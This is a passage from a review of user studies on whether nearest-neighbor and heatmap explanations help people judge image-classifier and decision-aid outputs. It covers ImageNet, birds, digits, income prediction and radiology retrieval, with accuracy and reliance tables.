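On ImageNet, which consists largely of familiar objects, people shown neighbors did significantly better than people shown GradCAM or main-object heatmaps. The neighbors often provided a contrast, as when the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet and the neighbors were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. On dog breeds, people shown neighbors did significantly worse than people shown only the label and score. The neighbors often belonged to a breed almost identical to the true one, and most people could not tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter.

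The dog result reversed when Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen made the conditions more realistic by leaving out the adversarial photographs and weighting the others by how often each kind occurs in the dataset. People shown nearest neighbors then judged 82.9% of the dog labels correctly, more than any other group. A rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence score was right on 81.1%. Most explanations made people more willing to accept a label, which helps when most labels are right and hurts when two thirds are wrong.

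Before each question, all participants, including the group with no explanation, read a short definition of the predicted class and looked at three random training images from it. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of adding similar cases to random ones, rather than the benefit of seeing any cases at all. Participants' prior knowledge also varied, and the researchers estimate that knowing a class beforehand raised accuracy by roughly 1 to 6 points.

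Eleven doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning also took the ImageNet test. The six who used neighbors averaged 76.7%, and the five who used GradCAM averaged 68.0%. They were experts in how the explanations work but not in the things photographed. Their scores indicate that the lay result was not due to inexperience with AI, but the groups are too small to show much more.

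### Familiar objects and unfamiliar birds

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen tested plain k-NN and two patch-matching classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, by showing people images that had voted on the label. The study had 709 lay participants, about 60 for each method on each dataset. Each person judged whether 30 labels were correct, and about half of the labels were wrong. With these classifiers, people saw up to five of the 20 voting images, all from the predicted class. With EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr they also saw boxes around the matched patches, and two other groups saw the same images without the boxes. A control group judged ResNet-50's labels and saw no voting images.

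| What people saw | ImageNet | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no neighbors | 81.56% | 65.50% |
| k-NN neighbors | 75.76% | 64.75% |
| EMD-Corr neighbors with boxes | 78.87% | 67.64% |
| The same neighbors without boxes | 77.72% | 64.12% |
| CHM-Corr neighbors with boxes | 77.23% | 69.72% |
| The same neighbors without boxes | 77.56% | 65.72% |

On ImageNet, people did best with no neighbors and worst with k-NN's neighbors. This is weak evidence that neighbors harm people's judgment of familiar objects, because each group judged a different classifier's answers on different photographs. ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to spot. The confidence scores also meant different things, since ResNet-50's was a softmax probability and the other classifiers' was the share of the 20 votes. Neighbors did help in the 2021 study, where every group judged the same network's labels on the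 same pool of photographs.

The groups with and without boxes provide a cleaner comparison because they saw the same photographs, labels and neighbors. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference. On birds, they raised accuracy significantly, by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 for CHM-Corr. Most people can already tell everyday objects apart, so participants may have needed less help with where to look on ImageNet.

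### Why a faithful neighbor can make a wrong label look right

On bird images, people shown the k-NN neighbors caught only 33% of the wrong labels, compared with 41% for people shown no neighbors and 53% for CHM-Corr users. The classifier had used the k-NN neighbors to vote on the label, yet seeing them made people more likely to accept a wrong one.

The cause is that the search selects images for their resemblance to the input. A k-NN classifier mislabels a bird when the encoder places it close to birds of another species, so the retrieved images resemble the input whether the label is right or wrong. In one example, k-NN and CHM-Corr both labeled a bird of the genus *Sayornis* as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the k-NN neighbors accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's rejected it.

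Showing only the predicted class makes the problem worse. Suppose 11 of the 20 voters are olive-sided flycatchers and nine are *Sayornis*. The user sees five olive-sided flycatchers and no *Sayornis*, and the only sign of the close vote is a confidence score of 55%. Each image shown is faithful in the sense that it helped produce the label, but the selection hides the evidence against that label.

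Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest two reasons why patch matching made people more skeptical. The images it retrieves are more varied, and the boxes sometimes land on uninformative background. Groups that saw the same images without boxes scored 64.1% and 65.7%, about the same as k-NN users, which is evidence that variety is not the full explanation. The second reason fits better, because a box around background shows the user that the classifier relied on something irrelevant.

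Skepticism can also lead people to reject correct labels. The table shows people's judgments of right and wrong bird labels separately. The last column applies the same rates to a classifier that is right 85% of the time, roughly as accurate as those in the study.

| What people saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy if 50% of labels are right | Accuracy if 85% are right |
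|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbors | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 82.6% |
| k-NN neighbors | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 86.8% |
| EMD-Corr with boxes | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| CHM-Corr with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 81.1% |

CHM-Corr users do best when half the labels are wrong, and k-NN users do best when 15% are wrong. In the second case, k-NN users are the only group to beat the 85% accuracy that a person would get by accepting every label. The two groups are equally accurate when about two thirds of the labels are right. The calculation assumes that people would accept and reject at the same rates with a more accurate classifier, which nobody has tested here. It still shows that the same behavior can support both the claim that k-NN neighbors cause over-trust and the claim that they help people decide. Which effect matters more depends on how often the classifier errs and how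 much harm an undetected error does.

People matter most for the hard inputs. The researchers also calculated accuracy when the classifier's most confident labels are accepted automatically and people decide the rest. On birds, this lowered the accuracy of k-NN from 87.4% to 86.7% and raised that of CHM-Corr from 85.5% to 86.3%. A classifier is wrong more often on its low-confidence inputs, so people's habit of accepting its labels does the most harm there. On ImageNet, all four combinations of people and classifier beat the classifier alone, by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points.

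### Showing the rival classes

If similar images from one class make that class look right, showing similar images from other classes could help. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested this with PCNN, which uses a trained comparator to re-rank a classifier's most probable classes. They recruited 60 lay people at their university and showed each of them 30 bird photographs with a predicted label. With each photograph, 33 people saw the five nearest images from the predicted class, and the other 27 saw the nearest image from each of the five most probable classes. Someone in the second group who was asked whether a bird was a Caspian tern could therefore see that elegant terns look very similar.

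| Five images from | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted class only | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| Each of the five likeliest classes | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

People who saw the rival images caught more than twice as many wrong labels, but also wrongly rejected more than twice as many right ones. At these rates, the rival images would no longer improve people's overall accuracy once the classifier was right more than about 71% of the time, and this one was right 88.6%. They would still be the better choice wherever accepting a wrong label does much more harm than double-checking a right one. They are also a more faithful explanation, because PCNN scores all five of them.

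k-NN users in the 2022 study accepted 67% of wrong bird labels, which is high. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues give the figure as 81.5%, but that is the share of all labels the users accepted, right and wrong.

Neighbors can also warn people that the AI may be wrong, by showing whether it was right on similar cases. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had people think aloud while they predicted incomes from census data or worked with short biographies. Participants saw two similar cases, each with its true label and the AI's label. If the AI had been wrong about both, they took this as a strong sign that it might be wrong again. Lists or highlights of important features rarely gave such a signal. Only the example-based explanations improved people's overall performance, although participants often said that the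 feature explanations were easier to use.

This display avoids the main weakness of the bird studies because the neighbors can contradict the AI's prediction. It is also unusual, since most systems show either the true labels or the predicted ones and search only cases that agree with the prediction.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, repeated the income task with language models in place of people. They gave 14 models the same kinds of help and ranked the conditions by accuracy. People had been most accurate with neighbors, less accurate with no AI advice and least accurate with feature explanations. Four of the models reproduced this order exactly, and the other ten matched it in part. The biography task was a less useful test because the models did so well without help that explanations could improve their accuracy only a little. The researchers recommend such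 tests as a supplement to human studies. The rankings compare average accuracy, so they don't show whether language models are misled by similar-looking cases as people are.

### Errors that seem less wrong

A neighbor can also change how people judge an error they have noticed. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, ran three user studies with a twin-system that classified handwritten digits. Some participants saw each classification with similar training images and some saw it alone, and the share of errors ranged from 3% to 60%. The images' only effect was that people who saw them rated wrong classifications as more correct than other participants did, though they still recognized the errors.

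In one sense, these people had learned something accurate, because the misread 6 in Kenny and Keane's earlier example is easier to understand beside zeros that look like sixes. But the ratings measured correctness, and an error is still just as wrong when people can understand it.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), which reports two experiments with 349 people, found that once the error rate rose above 4%, people trusted the classifier less and considered it less correct and less reasonable. Keane and colleagues confirm that showing retrieved cases as explanations did not soften this negative view. A developer who adds cases to win trust may therefore find that people become more lenient about single errors without trusting the system more.

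These participants had been reading digits since childhood. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) gave 96 English speakers the same task with familiar digits and with digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Participants first saw an average image of every digit, then judged 21 classifications in each script, nine of them wrong, with three neighbors shown each time.

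| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right classifications recognized as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors recognized as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of errors (1 = surely wrong, 5 = surely right) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Helpfulness of neighbors for errors (out of 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People missed most of the Kannada errors, yet rated the neighbors shown with them about as helpful as those shown with errors on familiar digits. They spent roughly 15 seconds on each item in both cases. A newcomer to the script doesn't know how much a digit can vary before it becomes a different one, and three similar images from the predicted class don't show this. Because everyone saw neighbors, the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them, but it does show that helpfulness ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation helped.

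### Abandoning a correct answer

In all the studies above, people judged an answer they had already seen, so the results don't show what they would have answered alone. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, first asked 274 people to name the bird in each of 12 photographs, with reference pictures to help. They then showed people the AI's suggestion, which was right for seven of the 12 photographs, and let them change their answers. Some people saw the suggestion alone, and others also saw a heatmap, the two nearest training images without labels, or those two images with heatmaps drawn on them.

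| Shown with the suggestion | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Heatmap | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Two neighbors | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Two neighbors with heatmaps | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw neighbors followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two neighbor groups combined were significantly worse at keeping a right answer than the group that saw only the suggestion, but significantly better at accepting good advice than the heatmap group. These effects roughly canceled out, and no type of explanation made people more accurate than the suggestion alone. The differences in reliance appeared only among participants who were already good at the task, who started with more right answers.

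A second part of the experiment, in which people saw a photograph with its explanation and had to guess the AI's answer, helps to explain this. When the AI was wrong and both neighbors came from the species it had predicted, people guessed its answer 34 percentage points more often than people with comparable heatmaps did. The neighbors helped people work out the AI's answer, but knowing that answer did not help them see that it was wrong. Casolin and colleagues point out that knowing what an AI predicted is different from knowing why.

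The neighbors in the bird study had no labels, unlike those in the income study, so people could not learn from them that the AI had misjudged similar birds. That may be one reason neighbors helped in the income study but not in the bird study, though the tasks were also very different.

### Clinicians and other experts

Most of these participants were lay people, while many proposed users are specialists, whose expertise may not protect them from being misled. According to Casolin and colleagues, Morrison and colleagues found that bird experts were more easily misled than other participants when the example images matched the AI's wrong suggestion. In a clinical study, Du and colleagues found no significant difference between examples and feature explanations in how often people accepted the AI's recommendations.

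Radiologists have used another kind of system, which retrieves similar scans and leaves the diagnosis to the reader. *Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* reports a test in which three novices and three resident physicians each read 50 chest CT scans covering 24 lung diseases. The reader marks the region that looks abnormal, and the system returns diseases with similar patterns. Readers can narrow the results by adding clinical facts, such as whether the patient smokes, and can consult a built-in textbook.

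The novices first read the scans unaided and diagnosed 18%, 28% and 44% of them correctly. Two months later, they read the same scans with the system and scored 84%, 82% and 90%, by far the largest gain in any of these studies. Letting readers choose the region may be part of the reason, because they then know what the search was supposed to match. But the textbook and the clinical facts could account for much of the gain, and no group read the scans a second time without help. The comparison also doesn't show how often a similar-looking scan led a reader from a right diagnosis to a wrong one.

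Other radiology studies measure how similar the retrieved scans look to the query scan. In *Evaluation of retrieval accuracy and visual similarity in content-based image retrieval*, two radiologists scored the similarity of retrieved chest scans from 1 to 5, averaging 3.8. One gave a 4 or 5 to 53% of the scans and the other to 76%, so the specialists disagreed about which cases were alike. *Mind the gap*, a review of these systems, lists greater diagnostic confidence among their main benefits. The bird studies are a reason to be careful with that claim, because reliably finding similar cases can raise a reader's confidence in a wrong diagnosis as easily as in a right one.
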